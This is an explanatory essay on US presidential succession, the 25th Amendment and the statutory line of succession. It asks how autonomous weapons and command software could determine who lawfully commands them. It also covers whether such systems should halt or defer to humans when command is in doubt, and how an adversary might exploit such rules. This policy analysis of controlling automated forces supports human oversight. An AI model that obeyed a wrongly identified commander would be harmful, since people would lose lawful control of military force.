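# Succession law and continuity-of-government plans as rules for automated forces

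## Who commands American forces, and why automated ones need the answer

Succession law determines who takes over a public office, or its powers, when the person in it dies, resigns, loses the post or becomes too ill to do the job. In the United States it also determines who commands the armed forces, because the Constitution gives that command to the president. Continuity-of-government plans are executive plans, often classified, for keeping a lawful government working after an attack or disaster. Lawmakers and officials wrote these laws and plans for human officers to follow. A newer question is whether they can also serve an automated force, meaning weapons and command software that can carry out military tasks without a person approving each step. The answer depends on details of the law that hardly matter in ordinary times.

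### The office and its powers

Article II of the Constitution makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy". The command comes with the office and requires no separate appointment or consent from any general. The Twentieth Amendment ends one presidential term and begins the next at noon on 20 January after an election, and command of all American forces passes to the new president at that moment. Lawful military orders pass down through a series of officials called the chain of command, in which the Secretary of Defense is directly below the president.

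That handover happens at a fixed time. Other handovers are harder to settle, and the law divides them into two kinds. A vacancy occurs when the holder dies, resigns or is removed, leaving the office empty. An inability occurs when the holder is alive and still in office but cannot do the job. The Constitution uses the word "inability" without defining it.

Vacancy and inability also have different legal results. Under the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice president becomes president if the office is vacant. If the president is unable to serve, the vice president becomes only acting president, exercising the president's powers without holding the office. On 19 November 2021, Kamala Harris was acting president for 85 minutes while Joe Biden was under anaesthetic for a medical procedure. Biden remained president throughout, but only Harris could exercise the president's authority to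 give military orders.

An officer or program that checks only who the president is can therefore get a true answer and still obey the wrong person. The check needs to establish who may exercise the president's powers at that moment. A vacancy cannot be reversed, and it usually leaves evidence, such as a body, a signed letter of resignation or a recorded vote in the Senate. An inability can begin without any document, as when the president has a stroke at night, and it can end within hours. The president and the people around the president may also disagree about whether it exists. If the president's aircraft disappears over an ocean, nobody may know for a long time whether the office is vacant or the president is merely out of reach.

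### Three questions about an order

Before a military unit acts on an order to attack that appears to come from the president, it needs to know who lawfully holds command, whether the message really comes from that person, and whether the order itself is lawful. People often treat these as one question. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the American rulebook for military trials, treats the authority of the person giving an order as one part of the order's lawfulness, which is reasonable for a court. For anyone designing a system, it helps to separate the questions, because answering them takes different tools and a unit can get any one of them wrong even if it gets the other two right.

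Codes and digital signatures are good evidence that the sender of a message had a particular key, but not that the key's owner still has the power to command. A president whose vice president and Cabinet have just declared him unable to serve may still have his authentication card, and the lawful acting president may have no working card. Authentication also depends on the succession question, because someone must specify who the right person is before the force can check that a message came from them. If the wrong person is named, every later check can pass and the force will carry out that person's orders.

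An order can be genuine and come from the rightful president but still be unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Military law lets subordinates presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and the standard example is an order to commit a crime. Teaching a machine to recognise patently illegal orders is a large, separate problem. Succession law has no bearing on it, and the subject here is who lawfully holds command.

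### Doubt among people and in programs

People can handle a doubtful succession without a rule written in advance. An officer who hears that the president may be dead can telephone the next headquarters, ask a lawyer, turn on the news or wait. Most military work does not depend on the president's identity from one hour to the next, so patrols and repairs continue while officials settle who is president. An officer who is given an order can also do something between obeying and refusing, such as asking for the order again or preparing to carry it out without yet doing so.

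A program cannot deliberate about who is in command unless its designers built in a way to do so. If it reaches a step that depends on who the lawful commander is and has no answer, it will continue with its last instructions, stop, or accept orders from whoever holds a working key. Its designers may never have deliberately chosen among these outcomes. Either the answer or a rule for what to do without one must therefore be in place before the crisis begins.

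Stopping when it is unsure who is in command is often the cautious choice for an automated force, but not when its drones are shielding a ship from incoming missiles. An enemy who learns of the rule would also have a reason to spread a convincing rumour of the president's death, since that could halt the force. If the force continues instead, it may be carrying out the wishes of someone who lost the right to command an hour ago. Both risks are greater when a thousand machines run the same program, because they will probably all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand officers in doubt will act in different ways and some will catch the others' mistakes.

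In most cases, it seems right for software to refer the question of who is in command to a person. But the designers must still decide which person, and an attack that kills the country's leaders could well cut the links to that person.

### What American policy requires so far

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026 to speed the adoption of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. It orders the Secretary of War to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The memorandum defines the chain of command as the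 "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control flow "to accomplish a lawful objective".

"Succession" here most naturally means a series of officials, one below another, rather than the replacement of one official by another over time. Even so, nobody can apply the definition without first determining who has lawfully succeeded to office. The chain consists of whoever is properly designated, but nothing in the memorandum establishes which law governs the designation or who confirms it. This omission doesn't matter on an ordinary day, when everyone knows who is in the chain. But if two people each claim the powers of the presidency, an engineer who consults the definition learns only that the system should respect whichever of them is right. The definition's closing words also make the chain's membership depend on whether the order is lawful.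 Read literally, they remove an official with an unlawful aim from the chain for that purpose, which may be more than the drafters intended.

Other parts of the memorandum have a similar gap. The White House defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward a given set of objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Neither definition specifies whose objectives or corrections count. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. That rule removes one possible outside check, so it matters more who speaks for the government. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain some of the missing detail.

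*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approved of its emphasis on a human chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier, and saw more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. He worried about trust, because such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thought the memorandum left open whether the company that made an AI, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use of it. These are serious objections, but they concern accountability and lawfulness, and both men wrote as though there would be one identifiable president at the top.

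The weapons policy that Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Above all, it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the weapons reach the field. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised defences that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles.

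The directive covers the three questions unevenly. It deals with tampering and lawfulness at some length. Designers must guard against interference by "unauthorized parties", and lawyers must review each weapon for consistency with domestic law and the law of war. But its policy and division of responsibilities take the commanders as given, and even the phrase "unauthorized parties" depends on someone having already settled who is authorised.

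One provision of the Department of Defense directive comes close to the rule needed when succession is in doubt. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from its operator. This provision addresses doubt about time and place, but a rule for doubt about command could take the same form. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems not to cover software that only drafts or relays orders, although a mistake about who is in command might well enter an automated force through such software.

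Trump gave the department 90 days, which ran out on 3 September 2026. As of 4 December 2026, no updated text appears to be public. In a letter of 12 June to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) criticized the deadline, warning that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents. None of the letter's six questions to the Pentagon concerned how a weapon would establish whose orders to follow, which is understandable, since friendly fire is the more immediate danger.

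The Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would need human supervision, some means of intervention or termination, a fail-safe route to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These provisions would guarantee that some human can take control of a weapon, but they would not help the weapon determine which human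 has the authority to do so if two try.

The bill has not become law. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026), a vote to begin Senate debate failed on 14 July, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. Negotiations were still under way on 28 November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* If no final bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Senate provisions might well return even then, because most of their wording comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee when his party takes control.

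Current policy keeps people in command. No public American document authorizes a machine to decide who is president, and today's drone crews take orders from a human superior they can telephone. The succession question concerns systems the Pentagon is still building and decisions commanders may later delegate to them.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a nominee as commander to reach the president by 7 January and for initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The command's stated mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces, so it is unclear how far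 it would direct them in combat.

The legal basis for the new command is in some dispute. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, 10 U.S.C. § 161, and must then notify Congress. It adds that the commander would need Senate confirmation and that the wider budget powers might need legislation. Section 161 supports the National Law Review's reading, since it directs the president to establish such commands through the Secretary of Defense. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If the command's powers rested on delegation, any software that checks authority would have to verify that delegation too.

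Hegseth has asked for about $50 billion to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. He may not get it, because the request is part of a $350 billion package and the House's budget resolution leaves room for only $60 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig. Even a few hundred thousand machines would be far too many for officers to approve each machine's every step, so much of what the force did in a crisis would follow from instructions that people had written months or years before.

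## How the vice president takes over: vacancy and inability

Instructions written in advance for automated forces would have to start from the 25th Amendment, which governs how a vice president takes over from a president. An engineer could treat each of its four sections as a procedure that takes events or signed documents as input and returns the person who holds the president's powers. The first three mostly work this way. Section 4, which covers a president who cannot or will not step aside, can leave two people claiming command, each with a legal argument.

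### An empty office

The original Constitution dealt with vacancy and inability in a single clause. When William Henry Harrison died in 1841, the first president to die in office, the clause did not make clear whether Vice President John Tyler had become president or was only exercising a president's powers. Tyler insisted that he was president, and his view prevailed. This precedent worked badly when a president was disabled. A gunman shot James Garfield in July 1881, and Garfield lay disabled for eleven weeks before he died, but Vice President Chester Arthur would not take over. John Feerick, a law professor who helped draft the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment* that Arthur refused partly because Tyler's precedent might make the change permanent even if Garfield recovered.

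Section 1 keeps Tyler's rule, but only for death, resignation and removal. In those cases the vice president becomes president without anyone having to sign or send anything further. Section 1 has applied once, when Richard Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974 and Gerald Ford succeeded him. It does not assign anyone to certify a president's death, so it does not settle who is president while a death is in doubt.

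Under Section 2, the president nominates a new vice president whenever that office is empty, and the nominee takes office once a majority of each house of Congress confirms the choice. Neither the president nor Congress has a deadline. An early draft gave the president 30 days to nominate someone, but the drafters dropped that limit. Nixon nominated Ford on 12 October 1973, and the House completed the confirmation on 6 December, 55 days later. Ford nominated Nelson Rockefeller on 20 August 1974, and he was confirmed on 19 December. The country had no vice president for 132 days that year. Nobody could have declared Ford unable under Section 4 during that time, because the vice president must sign the declaration.

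### The president's own letter

Under Section 3, a president hands over power by sending a letter to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is away. The letter declares that the president is unable to discharge the powers and duties of the office. The vice president then exercises them as acting president until the president sends the same two people a letter to the contrary. Feerick thinks the vice president's existing oath is sufficient, so no one can rely on a swearing-in to signal the transfer.

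The recorded transfers have all been short and for medical procedures. Ronald Reagan's, on 13 July 1985, lasted from 11:28 a.m. to 7:22 p.m., according to Neale (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, a report written for Congress. George W. Bush's lasted two and a quarter hours on 29 June 2002 and a little over two hours on 21 July 2007. Biden's, in 2021, was the shortest at 85 minutes. In 2002 Bush was awake by 7:31 a.m., after a 20-minute procedure, but Vice President Dick Cheney kept the powers until 9:24 because Bush's doctor recommended extra time in case the sedative had after-effects. A system that monitored Bush's medical condition instead of the letters transferring and reclaiming his powers would have wrongly identified him as in command for nearly two hours.

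Reagan's letter is harder to classify. He wrote that he would be "briefly and temporarily incapable" of doing the job and that Vice President George H. W. Bush would do it. But he also wrote that he did not believe the amendment's drafters had meant it for such a short procedure. His counsel, Fred Fielding, later said that Reagan did not want to set a precedent that would bind his successors. The letter had the content Section 3 requires and went to the right people, but in it Reagan disclaimed the section. Most scholars think he used Section 3 anyway. Senator Birch Bayh, the amendment's chief author, saw no other way the transfer could have happened, and Neale agrees. That seems right, but a program that looked for a citation of Section 3 would have left command with Reagan while he was under anaesthetic. George W. Bush avoided this problem by citing the section in all his letters.

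A president who has given up his powers under Section 3 can take them back whenever he chooses by sending a letter declaring himself fit. According to Neale, the drafters did not intend the vice president and Cabinet to be able to contest that return under Section 4, although nothing in the text seems to stop them from making a new declaration once the president is back. Under Section 4, as most scholars read it, a nearly identical letter starts a wait of up to four days. Anyone who receives such a letter therefore needs to know which section was used to transfer the president's powers.

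### When others declare the president unable

Section 4 covers a president who is unconscious, or who is impaired and will not admit it. Nobody has ever invoked it. To invoke it, the vice president and a majority of "the principal officers of the executive departments" send the Speaker and the president pro tempore a signed declaration that the president is unable to do the job. There are 15 departments, so the vice president and eight department heads are enough. The vice president takes over "immediately" as acting president, without a vote in Congress.

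The president keeps the office and can reply with a declaration that no inability exists. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to send a second declaration. If they do, Congress must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it has 21 days to decide. Only a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house keeps the vice president in charge. If either house falls short, or if the time runs out, the president resumes power.

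| State | Who holds the powers | What changes it | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government | President | The vice president and eight department heads send a declaration of inability | Declared inability |
| Declared inability | Vice president, as acting president | The president sends a declaration that no inability exists | Four-day window |
| Four-day window | Vice president, on the dominant reading | The vice president and a majority of department heads send a second declaration | Dispute before Congress |
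| Four-day window | Vice president, on the dominant reading | Four days pass without a second declaration, or the vice president or Cabinet accepts the president's return sooner | Ordinary government |
| Dispute before Congress | Vice president, as acting president | Two-thirds of each house find the president unable | Declared inability |
| Dispute before Congress | Vice president, as acting president | A vote falls short in either house, or 21 days run out | Ordinary government |
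| Any of the above | As above | The president dies or resigns, or the Senate removes him | The vice president becomes president |

The time limits were a compromise between the House and Senate, which passed different versions in 1965. House members William McCulloch and Richard Poff had pressed for deadlines, as Feerick recounts in his Heritage Foundation essay on Section 3. The Senate proposed seven days for the second declaration, and the House proposed two. The House proposed ten days for Congress to decide, and the Senate wanted no limit. Under the compromise, a vice president and eight department heads can keep a protesting president from power for up to 27 days, provided Congress does not vote sooner. The vote itself favors the president, since 34 senators can restore him even if every other member of Congress is against him.

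The amendment also sets no limit on how many times the procedure can repeat. A president who loses in Congress can send another declaration the next day, and a vice president and Cabinet who lose can declare the president unable again. *Other Questions*, a chapter of law professor Brian Kalt's book *Unable*, treats both as real possibilities that need careful handling. Bayh expected the political risk to make a president think hard before a second appeal, because repeated appeals would make Congress doubt his mental capacity.

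### What "unable" means

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), the drafters appear to have left "unable" undefined on purpose so that later officials could deal with unforeseen emergencies. They did give examples of what they meant. Bayh spoke of a president too impaired to make or communicate a decision about his own competence. Poff described a president unconscious or paralysed after an accident or illness, and one whose "mental debility" left him unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to step aside.

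Yale Law School's Rule of Law Clinic groups current opinion on presidential inability into three theories in *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026). Under the narrowest, a doctor must have diagnosed an incapacity. Under the broadest, a president is unable whenever the officials named in Section 4 declare it. The clinic prefers a middle position, under which officials may infer a medical inability from a pattern of conduct after consulting doctors who know the president. It would also count some plainly non-medical cases, such as a kidnapping, as inability.

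Others read the amendment more narrowly or more broadly. Ilya Shapiro argued in The Daily Wire that it addresses a narrow problem of incapacity and that Trump's critics misuse it when they complain about his rhetoric and decisions. Campos argued in *A Constitution for the Age of Demagogues* that it covers a president manifestly unsuited to the job. The clinic's position fits the drafting record best, because Poff's second case describes a state of mind without mentioning a diagnosis.

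The dispute matters less for the question of command than it first appears. Section 4 replaces a medical question that nobody can settle quickly with a factual one that people usually can, namely whether the vice president and a majority of the department heads have signed and sent a declaration. Rosen points out in *The 25th amendment makes presidential disability a political question* that nothing in the text prevents those officials from deciding for themselves what counts as inability. Courts would probably not intervene, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president might still call a declaration void because it was really about policy, but an officer or machine that accepted that argument would be substituting its own judgement for that of the people the Constitution names.

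Relying on signatures leaves a gap in command until enough people have signed. Bayh raised the case of a president "unconscious for 30 minutes when missiles were flying toward this country". During that half hour, the president would still hold every power of command but be unable to use it, and the vice president would have no power until at least eight other people had agreed. *How to Improve Presidential Succession*, by a Fordham University law clinic, proposes that the president sign a declaration in advance, which the vice president could activate in an emergency that left no time to consult the Cabinet. Section 3 lets a president fix the hour of a transfer beforehand, but it is less clear whether it also lets him set a condition and leave someone else to judge when it has been met.

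### Who may sign, and who may dismiss them

The "principal officers" are the Cabinet secretaries, on the understanding of both the drafters and the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*. Other people who attend Cabinet meetings, such as the ambassador to the United Nations, do not count. (The amendment has "executive departments" where it first describes the signatories and "executive department" where it describes them again. That is almost certainly a slip, which a lawyer would read past and a program that compared the words exactly would not.)

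It is less certain whether an acting secretary, a deputy or other official who runs a department while the top post is empty, counts. The amendment's text does not mention acting officials, but the evidence from 1965 favours counting them. The House Judiciary Committee's report said that an acting head could take part, and Senator Robert Kennedy assumed the same in debate. Feerick agrees in the Section 4 part of the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*. However, some senators questioned the idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, and Kalt calls the matter unclear.

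Whether acting department heads count can change the number of signatures needed. If three of the 15 departments have only acting heads and those heads count, a majority of the 15 officers is eight. If they do not count, there are arguably only 12 officers, and a majority is seven. A declaration signed by seven secretaries would then be valid only if acting heads do not count.

A president can create that situation deliberately by dismissing secretaries who seem likely to sign. Kennedy worried about this in 1965. He was thinking of Woodrow Wilson, who, while disabled by a stroke, dismissed his secretary of state for calling Cabinet meetings to keep the government running. The main protection is speed. Hot Air's *Can Trump be stopped?* (2021) pointed out that the vice president and secretaries don't have to follow parliamentary rules and could get a declaration to Congress within minutes,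 in theory before the president had dismissed enough of them to block it. The outcome may depend on whether the declaration or the dismissals count as sent first.

"Transmit" has no stated form either. The language seems to allow a messenger, an email or some other electronic means. Neale infers that the Speaker and the president pro tempore must receive a declaration before it takes effect, and suggests that they might issue an official acknowledgement. The Yale clinic argues in Just Security that the vice president becomes acting president when the letter goes out, whether or not anyone has received it. The clinic has the stronger textual argument, because the drafters of Section 4 used "receipt" of the second declaration to start the 21-day clock but did not use the word for the transfer of power. Receipt is also easier to obstruct than sending. The House had no Speaker for three weeks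 in October 2023, and the amendment has no rule for declarations sent while that office is vacant.

### The four days

The worst ambiguity is who holds power after the president replies. The text provides that a president who replies "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" a second declaration follows within four days. On the dominant reading, he gets his powers back only when the four days pass without a second declaration, when he wins in Congress, or when the vice president or Cabinet agrees to an earlier return. On the rival reading, he resumes power as soon as he sends his reply, and a second declaration can only take it away again.

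The rival reading, that the president regains his powers as soon as he sends his letter, fits badly with the rest of the text. If Congress finds the president unable, the vice president "shall continue" to exercise the powers, which he could not do if he had already stopped. If Congress does not, the president "shall resume" them, which implies that he has been without them in the meantime. The rival reading would also let the president dismiss the people entitled to contest his letter within minutes of sending it, which would make the check close to worthless. The reading does have some basis in the wording. "Shall resume" comes first in the sentence, with no "after four days" attached, and a person reading quickly could well take the second declaration as a challenge to a president who is already back in power.

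The history also supports waiting. Kalt, quoted at length in Hot Air (2018), finds a "clear message" in it that the president does not retake power at once, and Feerick and the Yale clinic agree. Kalt also concedes that the text is ambiguous and that commentators have often misread it. Even careful writers can make this mistake. Neale writes in the summary of his report that the president resumes office on sending the letter, but he describes a waiting period in the body.

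A weak argument can still do harm in a crisis. In *Talking Trump and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, Goldstein warned that political actors could use published misreadings of Section 4 to obstruct its proper use. Lawyers for a president fighting for his powers could cite those misreadings. No court has had a case in which to reject the rival reading, because no one has ever invoked Section 4.

### A contested afternoon

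Suppose that the vice president and exactly eight secretaries sign a declaration and send it at noon. At one o'clock the president dismisses three of the eight. At two he sends his own declaration that no inability exists. If a declaration takes effect when it is sent, the powers of command move as follows.

| Time | If the president must wait (dominant reading) | If the president returns at once (rival reading) |
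|---|---|---|
| Before noon | President | President |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | Vice president | Vice president |
| 1 to 2 p.m. | Vice president; the dismissals have no effect | Vice president; the dismissals have no effect |
| From 2 p.m. | Vice president, for up to four days unless a second declaration follows | President, who can now repeat the dismissals with effect |
| After a valid second declaration | Vice president, until Congress decides | Probably the vice president again, until Congress decides |

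The readings agree until two o'clock. At noon the president lost his powers, including the power to dismiss secretaries, so all eight are still in office. By the same logic, the vice president could presumably dismiss a secretary who had refused to sign. After two o'clock the readings lead to opposite conclusions, and an air base could receive authentic orders from both the president and the vice president at five past two.

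On the rival reading, the outcome then depends on the disputed question of whether acting secretaries count. The president dismisses the three secretaries again at one minute past two, this time with the power to do so, and their deputies become acting secretaries. Five of the original signatories remain. If acting secretaries count and the three deputies share their former chiefs' view, the vice president has eight of 15 and can send a valid second declaration. If acting secretaries do not count, the vice president has five of 12 and the president stays in power.

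A delay in delivery makes it harder to settle who is in command. Suppose the declaration is sent at noon but does not reach the Speaker until half past one. On the Yale clinic's view, nothing changes. On Neale's view, the president was still in command at one o'clock, so the dismissals were valid, and the declaration arrives with the signatures of five serving secretaries and three former ones. Its validity then depends on whether the signatories must be in office when they sign or when the declaration takes effect, and the amendment has no rule on this. If it is invalid, the president was in command all day and did not need to send his letter at two. Perfect records of every message would not resolve the dispute, because the parties could agree on all the times and still disagree about which one counts.

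Kalt, in *Section Four of the Twenty-fifth Amendment*, argues that the section makes it easy to sideline a president who cannot object and hard to sideline one who does. He expects officials to use it in only four situations. The first three are when the president cannot communicate, when he is so obviously impaired that nearly everyone agrees, and when he already faces impeachment and officials want to sideline him in the meantime. The fourth matters most to the armed forces: the president is arguably unable and is about to do something catastrophic and irreversible. If that were a military order, commanders might have only minutes to decide whose orders to follow, and the president would have the most reason to fight back.

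### How close officials have come

Reagan's aides discussed invoking Section 4 after a gunman shot him in 1981, but decided against it. In early 1987 an aide gave Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, a memo that called the president "inattentive and inept" and suggested considering Section 4. Baker met Reagan on 2 March, found him attentive and alert, and dropped the idea.

The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 led to more serious discussion of invoking Section 4 against Trump. Some Cabinet secretaries talked about it, and the education secretary, Betsy DeVos, reportedly supported it. The Yale clinic knows of no other department head who has ever done so. On 12 January the House voted 223 to 205 to call on Vice President Mike Pence to act. Pence refused, saying the amendment was meant for incapacity, not punishment. Had he and eight department heads acted that day, they could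 have kept Trump from power for the rest of his term without winning a vote in Congress. Trump had eight days left and Congress would have had 21 to decide, so his best hope of returning to power would have been an early vote.

Members of both parties have since called for the section's use. In July 2024, the day after Biden ended his campaign for re-election, Republican Representative Derrick Van Orden's *Van Orden Calls on Vice President Harris to Invoke the 25th Amendment* (2024) cited what he called Biden's cognitive decline. IBTimes UK's *What Is the 25th Amendment?* reports that some Democrats questioned Trump's mental acuity and urged the Cabinet to consider Section 4 after he threatened, in a post on 5 April 2026, to attack power plants and bridges in Iran. The White House defended his sharpness and energy. According to reports that the Yale clinic cites in Just Security, aides kept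 Trump out of real-time discussions during the rescue of a pilot in Iran that month because they thought his reactions would not help. Even if they did, Trump legally kept every power of command because nobody had sent a declaration.

### Another body in place of the Cabinet

Section 4 lets Congress replace the department heads with "such other body as Congress may by law provide". The main advantage of such a body is that a president could not dismiss its members. Congress has never created one. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat from Maryland, proposed commissions in 2017 and 2020, but neither proposal got a vote of the full House. He introduced a new version on 14 April 2026 with 50 co-sponsors. The commission would have 17 members, according to Cervantes in *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*. The four party leaders in Congress would appoint two each, each party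 would choose four former senior officials of the executive branch, and those 16 would elect a chair.

Congress would activate the commission through expedited procedures, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are at a Dangerous Precipice'*. The commission would then medically examine the president, but the vice president would still have to agree before any power was transferred. Mediaite's *House Democrats File Bill to Form 25th Amendment Commission* quotes a statement in which Raskin described the body as acting "alongside the Vice President and the Cabinet". That wording recalls a concern raised in 1965 by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, father of the later vice president, that the amendment could produce two bodies with equal authority at the same time. Bayh answered that a new body would replace the Cabinet. A statute would need to make that explicit, since otherwise the commission might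 find a president fit on the same day that eight secretaries declared him unable.

Some commentators also object that a commission would breach the separation of powers by giving the judgement to people outside the executive branch. Doctors may disagree, and a split medical report could make a vice president more reluctant to act. Raskin's 2017 bill allowed 72 hours for the examination and another 72 for the report, which might suit a slow decline but would be useless if a president collapsed during an attack. A commission that took the Cabinet's place entirely could leave the country worse prepared for that emergency, unless its members could also act within minutes.

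The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats won both chambers in November, but they cannot start Section 4 themselves or compel Vice President JD Vance to act, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) points out. They could pass a new version of the bill, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, the same majority that Section 4 requires to keep a president from power.

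## When there is no able vice president: the statutory line of succession

Every transfer of power under the 25th Amendment needs a vice president to receive it. When there is no vice president, or the vice president cannot serve either, a statute determines who acts as president. Article II of the Constitution lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President," and Congress has passed three laws doing so, in 1792, 1886 and 1947. The 1947 act, as amended, appears in the U.S. Code as *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), cited as 3 U.S.C. § 19. It places 17 officials in the line of succession.

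### The search in order

The statute works like a search down a list that stops at the first person who meets the conditions. The search begins when death, resignation, removal, inability or "failure to qualify" leaves neither a president nor a vice president to do the job. Congress did not define "qualify" in the act, but it roughly means to satisfy the legal requirements for taking up a post.

| Who | When the search reaches them | Personal conditions | What they give up |
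|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the House | At once | Constitutionally eligible to be president | Must resign as Speaker and from the House |
| President pro tempore of the Senate | There is no Speaker, or the Speaker fails to qualify | Constitutionally eligible | Must resign that post and the Senate seat |
| Highest-ranking Cabinet secretary | No president pro tempore can act | Constitutionally eligible, not disabled, confirmed by the Senate beforehand, not under impeachment by the House | Taking the presidential oath counts as resigning from the department |

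The secretaries rank by the age of their departments, from State, Treasury and Defense down to Homeland Security. The Constitution requires a successor to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years, so Henry Kissinger, a secretary of state born in Germany, would have been skipped. A successor under the statute is only acting president, even if the president and vice president are both dead.

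The resignation rule exists because the Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold another federal office at the same time. Under this rule, a Speaker who acted as president for one afternoon, while the president and vice president were both in surgery, could not simply go back to being Speaker that evening. She might reasonably decline to act as president, but the statute sets no deadline for her to decide.

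Congress also listed inability among the reasons for passing over a president pro tempore, but oddly, for the Speaker it wrote only "no Speaker" or a Speaker who "fails to qualify". An unconscious Speaker presumably fails to qualify, since she cannot resign her seat. It is less clear which phrase, if either, covers a missing Speaker.

### Whether legislators are "officers"

The two legislators at the top of the list may be constitutionally ineligible. The Constitution lets Congress choose an "Officer" to act as president, and the law professors Akhil and Vikram Amar argued in the Stanford Law Review in 1995 that members of Congress are not officers in that sense. Miller Baker, a lawyer, argued from the text in Senate testimony in 2003 that a sitting member cannot be an officer of the United States, because nobody "holding any Office under the United States" may sit in Congress (quoted in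 Neale, 2020, *Presidential Succession*). James Madison took the same side as a member of the House in 1792.

Akhil Amar told the 2003 hearing that the list can also reverse an election by giving the presidency to the party that lost. Legislators in the line of succession have a conflict of interest when they try a president. In 1868 the president pro tempore, Benjamin Wade, was next in line because there was no vice president, and had picked his Cabinet before he voted to remove Andrew Johnson, according to Feerick and John Rogan (2019) in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

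Howard Wasserman, another law professor, gave the best textual reply at the 2003 hearing. The Constitution usually refers to executive officials with a longer phrase, such as "Officers of the United States". The succession clause uses only "Officer", and Article I describes the Speaker and president pro tempore as officers of their own houses. Several men who had helped write the Constitution also disagreed with Madison in 1792, and Congress put both legislators on the list. Their example is weaker evidence because Federalists in the Senate wanted to keep the secretary of state, their opponent Thomas Jefferson, out of the line. Supporters of the 1947 act also cited *Lamar v. United States*, a 1916 case in which the Supreme Court treated a congressman as an officer of the government. But that case concerned a criminal law against impersonating officials, so it shows little about the Constitution.

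No court has settled whether legislators may succeed to the presidency. Steven Calabresi, answering the Amars in the same journal, treated succession as a "political question", one that judges leave to Congress and the president. The Amars may well be right about the text, but a military officer has no authority to strike down a statute. According to Brownell (2017), in *What to Do If Simultaneous Presidential and Vice Presidential Inability Struck Today*, the executive branch has long accepted that legislators may succeed. The danger is that a rival claimant will not accept it. LegBranch's *Congress, Fix the Succession Act* describes a hypothetical in which the Speaker and the secretary of state both announce that they are acting president.

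That is most likely when the Speaker belongs to the other party, which is common. Neale counted divided government in 42 of the 73 years after the 1947 act. Brownell (2021), in *Embrace of Legislative Succession*, thought it plausible that a Speaker could have become acting president during Trump's first impeachment in 2019, or in 2020. After the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the next two in line after Vance will presumably be Democrats.

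### Displacing someone who is already acting

A Cabinet secretary who becomes acting president may lose the job to a Speaker or president pro tempore who becomes available later, a process lawyers call "bumping". Under the statute, the secretary cannot continue once "a qualified and prior-entitled individual is able to act".

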